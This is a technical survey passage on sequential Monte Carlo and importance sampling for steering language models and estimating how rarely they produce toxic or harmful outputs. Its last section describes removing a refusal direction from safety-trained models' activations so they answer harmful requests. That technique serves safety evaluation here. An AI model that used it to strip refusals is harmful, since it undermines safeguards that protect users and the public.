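Researchers had used SMC on language problems for years before *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to steering large models. In the paper's library, LLaMPPL, a user writes a short program that specifies how to extend a text and what to check, and the library computes the weights. One example asks for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Masking lets the model write "mortg", which is within the limit but has no natural continuation. SMC can drop that particle as soon as the probability of the allowed tokens collapses.

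Lew and colleagues also changed the resampling step, because ordinary resampling produces duplicates that waste space in a small set of particles. They make K copies of each unfinished particle, extend the copies independently, and thin the larger set back to N without choosing any copy twice. They adjust the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. The library stores the model's internal results for every prefix, so particles with a common beginning don't process it again.

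Lew and colleagues' only quantitative experiment used a task called prompt intersection, where the goal is to find a completion that is likely under two prompts at once. They compared a proposal that chose tokens using only the first prompt, and accounted for the second through the weights, with one that used both prompts to choose each token. Both estimate the same normalising constant, which corresponds to μ here. Over ten runs at each particle count, the proposal that used both prompts had the higher average log estimate, which means it was closer to the true value because the bias is always downward. Lew and colleagues also show that the gap between the average log estimate and the true log constant is an upper bound on the KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the distribution of the sampled texts and the correct conditional distribution.

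Loula and colleagues tested the approach with ten particles on four practical tasks: stating the goal of a plan in a formal language, writing drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, writing Python for data analysis, and turning questions into SQL database queries. They used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 for every task except Python, for which they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each task also had a slower check on partial outputs, such as simulating the plan or running the unfinished program. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

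| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and check, without mask weights | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
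| All of these, with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Some Python entries are missing because the model already wrote grammatical code and needed no mask. The mask weights made little difference to the scores, and Loula and colleagues suggest that masking distorts these tasks less than ordinary prose. Resampling helped a lot where partial text gave a useful signal. For molecules, it had no effect on the score with the grammar alone, but raised it from 0.404 to 0.577 once the check could reject bad fragments early. For SQL, it made no real difference. The Python result is somewhat less convincing because the check looked for runtime errors on the same test case that the benchmark provides for scoring.

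Resampling also reduced the number of particles needed. With the check in place, five particles with resampling scored 0.552 on molecules, compared with 0.389 for fifty without it. For goals, ten with resampling scored 0.419, compared with 0.393 for fifty without it. For Python, the algorithm compared particles for resampling after each complete line instead of each token, so that it weighed programs at similar stages against each other. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies GenLM Control, the library that grew out of this work, to small models that must produce text with prescribed grammar.

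### Weights without testing every token

Computing the allowed mass exactly means testing every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, at every step. That is practical for a grammar but far too slow for an arbitrary program. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid most of the tests by drawing first and checking afterwards:

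1. Draw a token from the unmasked model and test it. If it fails, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The first token that passes becomes the next token of the text.
2. Add up the probabilities of the tokens rejected so far, and call the total ψ.
3. Go on drawing in the same way, without restoring the rejected tokens, until a token passes for the second time. This may be the same token as before, and it serves only for the estimate.
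4. Let n be the number of rejections in both rounds together. Estimate the allowed mass as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1).

The chosen token has exactly the distribution that masking would give it, and the estimate equals the allowed mass on average. For example, valid endings have probability 0.01 in the step after A. If a single banned token has the other 0.99, the first draw is the banned token with probability 0.99, and the estimate is 0.01/2 = 0.005. With probability 0.0099, the first draw is allowed and the second is the banned token, which gives an estimate of 0.5. With probability 0.0001, both draws are allowed, which gives an estimate of 1. The average estimate is 0.00495 + 0.00495 + 0.0001 = 0.01, which equals the allowed mass.

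An unbiased estimate is enough for SMC because the argument that μ̂ is unbiased used only the expected weight after each step, and multiplying by a random number with the right mean preserves that expectation. The estimate does add variance. Its relative variance in the hand-worked step is about 25, whereas a full mask would give the factor exactly. Such steps seem to be uncommon. On a pattern-matching task where the team also computed the full masks, the model's likely tokens usually satisfied the constraint already, and the algorithm typically tested only two or three tokens.

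On that task, full masking took 6.91 seconds per output and the drawing method without weights took 0.13 seconds. Their accuracy was similar. Lipkin and colleagues compared their complete method, run with five particles, with an SMC method that drew tokens without masking and used the constraint only to filter its ten particles. The complete method scored 0.990 against 0.796 on pattern matching and 0.903 against 0.866 on JSON, but it was slower on JSON, taking 10.5 seconds against 6.3. Adding weights and resampling raised accuracy on JSON, goals and SQL, but not on molecules or pattern matching. In those last two tasks, the test permits a token only if some valid continuation exists, so masking leads to fewer dead ends.

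### Good text and accurate frequencies

High task scores are weak evidence that μ̂ is accurate, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. If an error multiplied all ten weights by 1,000, the program would return the same outputs with the same probabilities, but μ̂ would be 1,000 times too high. In the two-token example, if all three particles draw A, all three outputs are valid but the estimate is ten times too low.

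The theoretical guarantees also differ. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses the method to combine several models, points out that the estimate of the normalising constant is unbiased, while the estimated distribution over texts is biased for any finite number of particles. More particles reduce that bias. For the frequency, the concern is how much the estimates vary from run to run.

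Besides accuracy, Loula and colleagues compared how well each method's outputs matched the correct distribution, using the average log weight over 100 runs on one problem per task. Omitting the mask weights made the match clearly worse in all four tasks, even where accuracy had hardly changed. Resampling improved the match significantly only for the Python and goals tasks. Because the average log weight includes the unknown log μ, it can rank methods on a problem but can't show how far any of them is from the true frequency. For their main comparisons, Lipkin and colleagues chose task scores rather than measures of how accurately the sampler estimates the allowed mass.

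A direct test would use events with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand, which are common enough to estimate by direct sampling, and compare that estimate with the mean and spread of μ̂ over many runs. Good results at one in a thousand wouldn't guarantee good results at one in a million, where success may depend on a beginning that no particle draws.

### How particles fail

Resampling relies on a partial sequence's weight being a fair guide to its final weight. When it isn't, resampling can make the estimate worse. Suppose the first token is C or D with equal probability. After C, the allowed masses at the next two steps are 0.9 and 0.001. After D, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Sequences starting with D hold 99% of the valid probability, and μ is about 0.045, but after the first of those two steps their weight is only one-ninth that of sequences starting with C.

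With ten particles, five of each kind, and no resampling, the average final weight is exactly μ. If the algorithm resamples after the second token, each new particle has only a 10% chance of descending from a D particle, and in 35% of runs no D particle survives. The estimate in those runs is 0.0005, about ninety times too low. In the other runs, the surviving D particles carry more weight than before, which keeps the long-run average correct. The effective sample size after the second token is 6.1 out of 10, so a resampling threshold of one-third would not trigger resampling, but the threshold of nine-tenths that Loula and colleagues used in one comparison would.

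A better score for partial text would avoid the mistake. Dang and colleagues use their hidden Markov model for this score as well as for the proposal. They multiply the language model's probability of the text so far by the hidden Markov model's estimate of how likely that text is to end validly. In the C/D example, an accurate estimate would favour D from the first token. Twisted SMC, the subject of the next section, learns such look-ahead scores.

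Even with good scores, repeated resampling reduces the variety of early text, because each round permanently removes some particles and the survivors share more of their history. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) describes how, for any position in the sequence, all particles share the same text up to that position after enough later steps. With ten equally weighted particles, this takes about twenty resamplings on average, and fewer if the weights are unequal.

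The damage depends on what the evaluator is estimating. In the five-pair example, every surviving particle may have the same first pair without harming μ̂, because all the original particles contributed to the first factor of the product. But if the evaluator uses the survivors to estimate the share of valid outputs that begin with B, the estimate will be 0% or 100%, when the true share is 91%. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) describes the resulting high variance in estimates that depend on whole histories. In ordinary text μ̂ also becomes less reliable, because later weights depend on the beginning and the later factors then come from a single beginning. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because all weights are equal just after resampling, so it equals N even if the particles are N copies of one text.

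Resampling less often slows the loss of ancestors, but *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) notes that without any resampling the variance usually grows exponentially with length. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which steers text towards a high reward, follows resampling with Metropolis–Hastings moves. These are random revisions that the algorithm accepts or rejects in a way that preserves the target distribution, and they can make identical copies differ again.

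An evaluator can also run several separate groups of particles and average their estimates, which keeps the result unbiased. An error bar requires separate runs anyway, because particles within a run share ancestors, and treating them as N independent draws would usually make the standard error too small.

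## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for undesirable outputs

A toxicity classifier normally scores only complete stories, so SMC can't use it to guide resampling before a story is finished. Twisted SMC adds a twist function ψ, a learned score for partial texts that approximates, up to a constant factor, the probability that the event will occur in the finished text.

### Why the ideal twist gives an exact answer

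The ideal twist is g, the true chance that a partial text ends in the event. At each token, twisted SMC multiplies a particle's weight by

[p(u | text) / q(u | text)] · [ψ(text + u) / ψ(text)]

The judge's verdict replaces ψ on finished text, and the empty text has a score of 1. Suppose that ψ equals g and that q is the perfect proposal, which multiplies each token's probability by g(text + u) / g(text). The two ratios then cancel, so every factor is 1 except the first, which is μ because the algorithm scores the empty text as 1 when its true chance is μ. A single particle therefore gives μ exactly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove this result and show that it needs both the right scores and the right proposal. If the tokens came from the unsteered model instead, the factors would vary from token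 to token even with perfect scores.

The twist ψ can be wrong by a constant factor at each length without changing the final weight, because the intermediate scores cancel. A twist with exactly the right proportions between partial texts would still give μ from one particle, because the last factor in the weight compares ψ with the judge's verdict, whose scale is fixed. Computing the ideal twist is therefore at least as hard as finding μ, and any usable ψ is an approximation.

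As *Foresight* (2026), which learns twists for rare events by training a classifier, notes, any positive twist keeps the estimator unbiased. By contrast, reading the event probability directly off the classifier gives a biased answer if the classifier is miscalibrated. Errors in the twist do affect the variance. Take the earlier two-token example, where g is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, and suppose the proposal handles the last token perfectly, so that only the twist after the first token can be wrong:

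| Twist after A | Twist after B | Share of draws starting with B | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (exact) | 0.9 (exact) | 91% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 (exact) | 83% | about 4 |
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 1 (no look-ahead) | 10% | about 730 |
| 0.01 (exact) | 0.0009 | 1% | about 8,250 |

Overrating A by a factor of two has almost no effect on efficiency. But if the twist underrates B by a factor of 1,000, only one draw in a hundred starts with B, although B accounts for 91% of the event. This is worse than using no twist, and worse than direct sampling, which needs about 910 draws.

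Another use of g involves no steering. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guess at g for the empty text and corrects it along each sampled text. At every token, the method adds the average of the guessed g over all possible next tokens and subtracts the guess for the current text. The result is unbiased for any fixed guess, and if the guess is g itself, every correction is zero. The method can also refine an estimate made with a biased proposal. With learned guesses, it reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' importance sampling estimator by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations from the original method.

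### Steering with an approximate twist

Zhao and colleagues describe the problem more generally. They multiply the target model's probability for each finished text by a nonnegative score, then divide the products by their sum to get a new distribution. If the score is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the new distribution is q*, the target model restricted to the event, and the sum is μ. The score can also be graded, such as a classifier's probability that the text is toxic, in which case the sum is the average of that probability over the model's outputs. The same algorithm covers both cases.

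The twist ψ defines an intermediate distribution over partial texts of each length, proportional to p(text) · ψ(text). With the ideal twist, this is exactly the distribution of the beginnings of texts drawn from q*. Resampling moves the particles towards the intermediate distribution at each step.

The twist can also choose the tokens. Zhao and colleagues show that the proposal with the least variance in the next weight is

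q(u | text) = p(u | text) · ψ(text + u) / Σ p(v | text) · ψ(text + v), where the sum runs over every token v

The twist-induced proposal samples each next token in proportion to the model's probability for that token times ψ of the text with the token added. The particle's weight is then multiplied by the sum of these products over all possible next tokens, divided by ψ of the current text. This factor is the same whichever token is drawn. Masked decoding is the special case in which ψ is 1 for permitted text and 0 for banned text, so the factor is the total probability the model gives to permitted next tokens.

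This proposal requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so Zhao and colleagues design the twist network to output them all at once. At the last token, the true score comes from the judge, a separate classifier that would take too long to run on tens of thousands of possible endings. They instead choose the last token with a learned approximation, run the classifier once on the finished text, and multiply the weight by the true score divided by the approximation.

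### Contrastive twist learning

To train the twist, Zhao and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from the beginnings of q* texts to the twist's intermediate distribution, summed over all lengths. The log of the intermediate distribution is log p + log ψ minus the log of its rescaling constant. Only the last two terms depend on the network's parameters, and differentiating them gives the direction in which to adjust the network at each length:

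(average gradient of log ψ over beginnings of q* texts) − (average gradient of log ψ over texts from the intermediate distribution)

The training step raises the scores of beginnings that lead to the event and lowers scores that the current twist sets too high. When the two distributions match, the averages cancel. Zhao and colleagues call the method contrastive twist learning because it contrasts two sets of samples.

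Neither set is easy to obtain, so the algorithm approximates both:

1. Draw a batch of complete texts with the current twist and weight them using the judge's scores. These stand in for samples from q*.
2. Cut those texts short at every length to obtain positive examples.
3. Draw partial texts and weight them using only the current twist, which gives the negative examples.
4. Adjust the network and repeat.

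If ordinary sampling produces the event often enough, exact samples from rejection sampling can replace the approximate positives.

This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a twist that gives a low score to a beginning that is common under q*, which is the mistake in the last row of the table. Zhao and colleagues also train each length separately, hoping that errors at early tokens won't make the algorithm discard beginnings that would have done well.

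They compared this training method with three existing ones. The first, based on reinforcement learning, adjusts the scores until each matches the average score of its one-token continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. The values of g have this property. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the beginnings of texts drawn from q* from the beginnings of ordinary texts. FUDGE continues each beginning with the unsteered model and trains the twist to predict whether the event occurs.

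### Bounds from both sides

Testing a twist requires knowing how far its estimates are from the true value. The average of log μ̂ over ordinary runs gives a lower bound on log μ. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound, which requires at least one exact sample from q*.

The simplest version has no resampling. An ordinary run makes N draws from the proposal q and averages their weights. For the upper bound, the evaluator puts an exact sample from q* in one randomly chosen position and fills the other N − 1 positions with draws from q. The probability of a particular batch y₁, …, y_N is then

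(1/N) · Σᵢ q*(yᵢ) · (product of q(yⱼ) over the other positions)

Every text in the event has q*(y) = p(y)/μ = w(y) · q(y)/μ, and texts outside it have weight zero. Substituting this gives

P_planted(batch) = P_ordinary(batch) · μ̂(batch)/μ

A planted batch is therefore as likely as an ordinary one, multiplied by how much its estimate exceeds the true value. Taking logs and averaging over each kind of batch gives

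average of log μ̂ over ordinary batches = log μ − KL(ordinary ‖ planted)

average of log μ̂ over planted batches = log μ + KL(planted ‖ ordinary)

A KL divergence is never negative, so log μ lies between the two averages. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result for SMC with resampling, where every resampling step must keep at least one copy of the planted text's beginning. The other particles evolve as usual.

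The gap between the averages equals the sum of the two divergences. It is at least as large as the corresponding sum between q* and the distribution of one text picked from an ordinary run. A small gap therefore means that the frequency estimate is accurate and that the sampled texts are distributed close to q*.

In the two-token example with three masked draws, the average log estimate is −3.66 for ordinary batches and −1.31 for planted batches. These correspond to probabilities of 0.026 and 0.27, and the true probability, 0.099, lies between them. With 100 draws, the gap between the average logs shrinks from 2.35 to about 0.08.

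The upper bound can also reveal a failure that doesn't show in an ordinary run. With ten draws and the twist that underrates B by a factor of 1,000, about 91% of ordinary runs have no draw that starts with B. In those runs all the weights are equal and the estimate is 0.009. The effective sample size is the full ten, so nothing looks wrong. But 91% of exact samples start with B, and planting one of these among the ten draws raises the estimate to about 0.9. The two averages correspond to probabilities of 0.014 and 0.66, and this wide gap reveals the failure.

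Exact samples are hard to get for very rare events, which are the cases that matter most. Rejection sampling needs about a million draws to find one example of a one-in-a-million event, and those draws already give a rough direct estimate of the event's probability. The upper bound is therefore more useful for validating a method on moderately rare events than for measuring very rare ones.

For some tasks, an evaluator can easily get an exact sample. Suppose the task is to write 15 tokens that lead into a given passage of ten. The evaluator has the model write 25 tokens and treats the last ten as the given passage, so the first 15 are an exact sample of what should come before it. This works only when the model produced the passage. It doesn't help an evaluator who wants samples of a specific rare event, such as a toxic answer, because the model hardly ever produces one.

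The lower bound has a separate problem with yes-or-no events. A run with no hits gives μ̂ = 0, and the log of zero is minus infinity. If such a run is possible, the average of log μ̂ over all possible runs is also minus infinity, so the bound is useless. A few runs that all contain hits can still give a finite average, but it isn't the average in the bound. The upper bound remains finite because every planted run contains a hit. Graded scores that are always above zero avoid this problem, but they measure a different quantity.

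### Toxic stories, bad reviews and missing text

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Every story began "Once upon a time, there was a". The event was a story that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. They trained the twist by contrastive learning with approximate positives, then compared the upper and lower bounds for different numbers of particles.

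Ordinary draws usually contained no hits, so their lower bound was uninformative. When tokens were sampled from the unsteered model and the twist was used only for resampling, the bounds came close together only with many particles. Using the twist to sample tokens as well gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made little difference because the proposal already included the information in the twist.

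In the other experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured how well a single steered draw matched q*, now defined by graded scores. For toxicity, the score was the classifier's probability that the TinyStories output was toxic. For reviews, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the score was a second classifier's probability of a one-star rating. For infilling, TinyStories wrote the 15 tokens before ten given tokens, and the results were averaged over 2,000 such passages. Two of the compared methods train a proposal directly: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPG, which trains the proposal to give high probability to samples from q*. The table shows KL(q* ‖ q), where lower is better.

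| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Reinforcement learning twist | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twist | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twist | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG proposal | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO proposal | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

These divergences put a floor under the number of draws needed for a frequency estimate. The average squared weight, divided by the square of the true value, equals the average of q*/q over texts from q*. By Jensen's inequality that is at least e^KL, so

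relative variance per draw ≥ e^KL − 1

For toxic stories, 1.07 implies at least 190 draws for a 10% error. For infilling, DPG's 4.90 implies at least 13,000, and the contrastive twist's 8.87 implies about 700,000. The number of draws actually needed may be much higher, because a few very large weights can dominate the variance while hardly changing the average log weight.

When Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction, PPO did best on toxic stories, with 0.98 against 1.11 for the contrastive twist. PPO minimises the divergence in that direction, which puts little penalty on leaving out part of q*. Such omissions are the greater danger for frequency estimation. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available for training, as they were for infilling, and contrastive learning when they aren't.

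These results date from 2024 and come from very small models and short texts. Later tests were less favourable. Liu and colleagues used the method as a baseline in October 2026. On a TinyStories event with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, its estimates averaged 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, but 12.5% of the runs produced no hits. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates were 54% to 100% too low.

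### Learning from an event that never appears

Contrastive learning needs positive examples, which for a yes-or-no event are hits, the outputs where the event occurs. If a batch contains no hits, every positive weight is zero and the training step has no examples whose twist values it can raise. Yang and colleagues object that this makes training circular. Ordinary generation yields an average of one hit per 1/μ draws, so learning the twist is itself a difficult rare-event problem.

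The circularity is only partial, because a few hits can improve the twist enough to produce more hits, which improve it further. The toxic story experiment shows that this can work without a supply of exact samples, at least for an event that appears once in hundreds of thousands of draws. An evaluator who needs many estimates can also spread the training compute over all of them. But for a single estimate, if finding the first hits takes about 1/μ draws, most of the potential saving in compute is lost.

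A graded score lets the network learn before the first hit. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which builds on the twists of Zhao and colleagues, uses both a threshold on a reward and an exponential function of it. The exponential function gives every text a positive score, so the network can learn even from a text that is only slightly worse. A twist trained this way can serve as the starting point for the threshold event, but the final weights must still use the threshold, or they will estimate a different quantity.

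*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) also reports that learning is difficult when the desired outputs are unlikely, because the reward is sparse and uninformative. Its method repeatedly retrains the base model on its own steered outputs to make the desired outputs more common. For frequency estimation, the retrained model can only be part of the proposal, because the aim is to estimate how often the original model produces the event.

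### Approaching the event in levels

Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng (2026) combine twists with a series of progressively rarer events in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Re and colleagues cite it as an application of SMC to rare-event estimation. The multilevel idea itself is older. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a general version, adaptive multilevel splitting, for an event in which a score s reaches a threshold τ. It sets intermediate thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ and writes the event probability as a product:

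μ = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The algorithm draws a population of samples and sets the first threshold from their scores, for example so that the top tenth pass. It discards the rest, copies the samples that passed, and randomly revises the copies so that they differ but stay above the threshold. It then sets the next threshold from the new scores. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each threshold.

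If the draws at each level were independent, an event of probability 10⁻⁶ could be split into six levels of probability 0.1, each with a relative variance of 9 per draw. The relative variances roughly add, so 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 in total, would give a 10% error, compared with 100 million draws for direct sampling. Real algorithms do worse because the survivors at each level share ancestors and the random revisions only partly remove the resemblance.

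Training twists in levels, from common events to rare ones, avoids the circularity of twist learning. Ordinary samples contain plenty of hits for a first event of probability 0.1, so an evaluator can train a twist on them. Most texts drawn with that twist are in the first event, and if the twist fits well, about a tenth also reach the second. Those texts become the positive examples for the next twist, and the process repeats up to the real threshold. The evaluator can then fix the last twist and make a fresh SMC run, weighted with the original model's probabilities and the final judge. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any positive twist, even if training at the earlier levels went badly.

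This requires a score that rises gradually as samples get closer to the event. Yang and colleagues make the same point about multilevel methods in general, where the score must both define the event and rank samples by how close they are to it. A toxicity classifier may do this reasonably well, since mildly rude stories probably resemble toxic ones. Printing one particular password has no natural halfway stage, so the evaluator would have to invent a score for it.

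The levels can also lead the twist towards the wrong part of the event. Suppose one story in ten passes the first threshold. Of those, 99.9% contain insults and 0.1% contain threats. Only one insulting story in 10,000 reaches the final threshold, but 90% of the threatening ones do. Threats therefore account for 90% of the final event, whose total probability is about 10⁻⁴. A training set of 500 first-level hits has a 61% chance of containing no threats, so the trained twist may steer generation away from them. Later levels would then concentrate on insults, and a typical final run would estimate the event's probability at about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true value. Larger populations at the early levels reduce this risk.

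The October 2026 tests leave open how much levels help in practice. All four people who wrote the multilevel paper also worked on those tests, but the main results use the 2024 method as the twisted SMC baseline.

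## Importance sampling with activation steering

Learning a twist takes training, and for a yes-or-no event the training requires samples in which the event occurs. It takes less compute to get a proposal by altering the target model's activations while it writes, so that it refuses less often. Angell and colleagues use such a steered model to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to a fixed request. They train no new network and tune only three settings: how strongly to steer, how much of the target model to mix back in, and when to stop steering.

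### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, the activation, and passes it to the next layer. Angell and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector:

r = (mean over harmful requests − mean over harmless requests) / length of that difference

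Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so r points roughly towards refusal. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for r. They kept one whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests from a separate set, while hardly changing its outputs on harmless ones. To steer, a program removes part of the activation h that lies along r, at every layer and token:

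h_new = h − λ · (r · h) · r

The strength λ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the refusal component entirely.

The steered model gives every next token nonzero probability, so the weighted estimate is unbiased even if r is weakly related to refusal. A poor choice of r only leads to fewer hits or more uneven weights.

Yang and colleagues object that this method, like learned twists, depends on examples of the event. For refusal, this is only partly right. The vector comes from requests alone, and although tuning the settings requires harmful answers, steered models produce plenty of them. The objection is stronger for an event with no known direction, such as an agent deleting important data.

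### Mixing in the target model

Stronger steering raises the event rate r of the first section, but it also moves the wording of harmful answers away from the target model's own. To limit the damage, Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token. With share a for the target model, the probability of the next token u is

q_mix(u) = (1 − a) · q_steered(u) + a · p(u)

This is at least a · p(u), so no per-token ratio p/q_mix can exceed 1/a. The weight of an answer of T tokens is a product of T such ratios, so the only guarantee is

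w(y) ≤ (1/a)^T = a^−T

Mixing the two models at each token with a = 0.1 gives a limit of 10²⁰⁰ on the weight of a 200-token answer, which is too large to be useful. We can instead mix whole answers, generating each one entirely from the target model with probability a and entirely from the steered model otherwise. The proposal's probability for an answer y is then at least a · p(y), so the weight is at most 1/a, whatever the answer's length.

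For example, take one harmful answer of 200 tokens, and suppose the steered model gives each token a fixed fraction of its probability under the target model. With a = 0.1, the weight of that answer is:

| Steered probability per token, relative to the target | No mixing | Mixing at every token | Mixing whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 10 |
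| 50% | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 8 × 10⁵¹ | 10 |

In practice, an answer with a weight of 10⁸ never turns up in the sample, and the estimate comes out too low.

Mixing whole answers also limits the variance. The average of w²Φ under the proposal equals the sum of p(y) · w(y) over the event, which is at most μ/a. At a = 0.1, the evaluator needs at most about ten times as many draws as direct sampling, however bad the steering is. If the steering was already good, mixing raises the average squared weight by at most a factor of 1/(1 − a), an increase of about 11% at a = 0.1. Mixing requires only the token probabilities the evaluator already computes.

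### Switching back to the target model

The third setting avoids most of this problem by having the steered model write only the first s tokens and the target model write the rest. From token s + 1 onwards the two probabilities are identical, so their ratio is 1 and only the first s tokens affect the weight. If the evaluator also mixes at every token, the upper limit on the weight falls from a^−T to a^−s. With a = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 32.

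Switching early works for refusals because a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses. In one pair of answers from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal and its harmful answer to the same request already differ at the second word.

Suppose a model opens with compliant words once in 1,000 answers, and every answer that opens this way counts as harmful. Steering raises the share of compliant openings to one half. If steering stops after the opening, every answer with a compliant opening has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the only error comes from the half of the draws without one. Suppose instead that steering continues for another 195 tokens, each with two equally harmful wordings. Their probabilities are 50% each under the target model, but 60% and 40% under the steered model. The average squared ratio of target to steered probability is 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4 ≈ 1.042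 per token, which compounds to about 2,900 over 195 tokens.

| Sampling | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 999 | 99,900 |
| Steering throughout | about 5,730 | about 573,000 |
| Steering the opening only | 1 | 100 |

The steering that continues after the opening gains no extra hits here, yet it makes the method worse than direct sampling.

Switching can still miss answers that turn harmful late. Suppose that, in addition, one in 1,000 of the target model's answers that open with a refusal goes on to comply, which doubles μ to 0.002. The steered model opens with a refusal only half the time, so 1,000 draws contain an average of 0.5 of these late hits, each with a weight of about 2. About 61% of such runs contain none and give an estimate near 0.001, half the true value.

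### Choosing the settings

Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for tuning proposals:

1. Take a tenth of the requests and generate answers to them, picking the three settings at random for each answer.
2. Give each harmful answer its importance weight, so that the weighted answers stand in for draws from the perfect proposal q*.
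3. For every combination φ on a grid of settings, compute the score (1/k) · Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ) log q_φ(yᵢ) over the k saved answers.
4. Keep the combination with the highest score and use it for all requests.

Maximising this score is the same as minimising KL(q* ‖ q_φ), which becomes very large when the proposal gives too little probability to part of the event. The search also takes little compute, because the program rescores saved text instead of generating new answers for each combination.

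However, as with twists, low KL divergence doesn't ensure low variance. The search also can't penalise a setting for missing harmful answers that none of the random settings produced.

The formula also weights requests unequally when its sum runs over several of them. For a single request, the average of wΦ is μ, and the derivation drops a factor of 1/μ because it is the same for every φ. But μ differs between requests, so one with μ = 0.1 counts a thousand times as much as one with μ = 10⁻⁴. The chosen settings would then suit the requests that need importance sampling least. Dividing each request's weights by their total would correct this.

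### The test on harmful requests

The main test used the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge, without any jailbreak wording. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The first section gave the direct sampling result for Llama-3.1-8B. The table adds the other four models and shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from each:

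| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 draws | None of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The number of draws can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 draws per request, and to more requests beyond that.

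Angell and colleagues then made 1,000 weighted draws per request and compared the estimates with those from the 10,000 direct draws. Most agreed closely, and the weighted estimates approached the 10,000-draw values in far fewer draws than direct sampling did. In a separate comparison with 500 weighted draws, the settings from the cross-entropy search had a lower mean squared error than several fixed steering strengths for every model. That measure mostly reflects the common events, since a 10% error at μ = 0.1 adds more to it than estimating zero for an event of probability 10⁻⁴.

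Angell and colleagues claim that their method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. These figures exclude the compute used to search for settings and to score each answer under a second model. Both steps take modest compute when the evaluator spreads the search over 313 requests.

The comparison is least informative for the rarest events. A request with μ = 10⁻³ produces about ten hits in 10,000 direct draws, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. At μ = 10⁻⁴, the expected number of hits is one, so the standard error is as large as the value. Even if 500 weighted draws match this precision, they establish little more than the order of magnitude. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 50,000 weighted draws.

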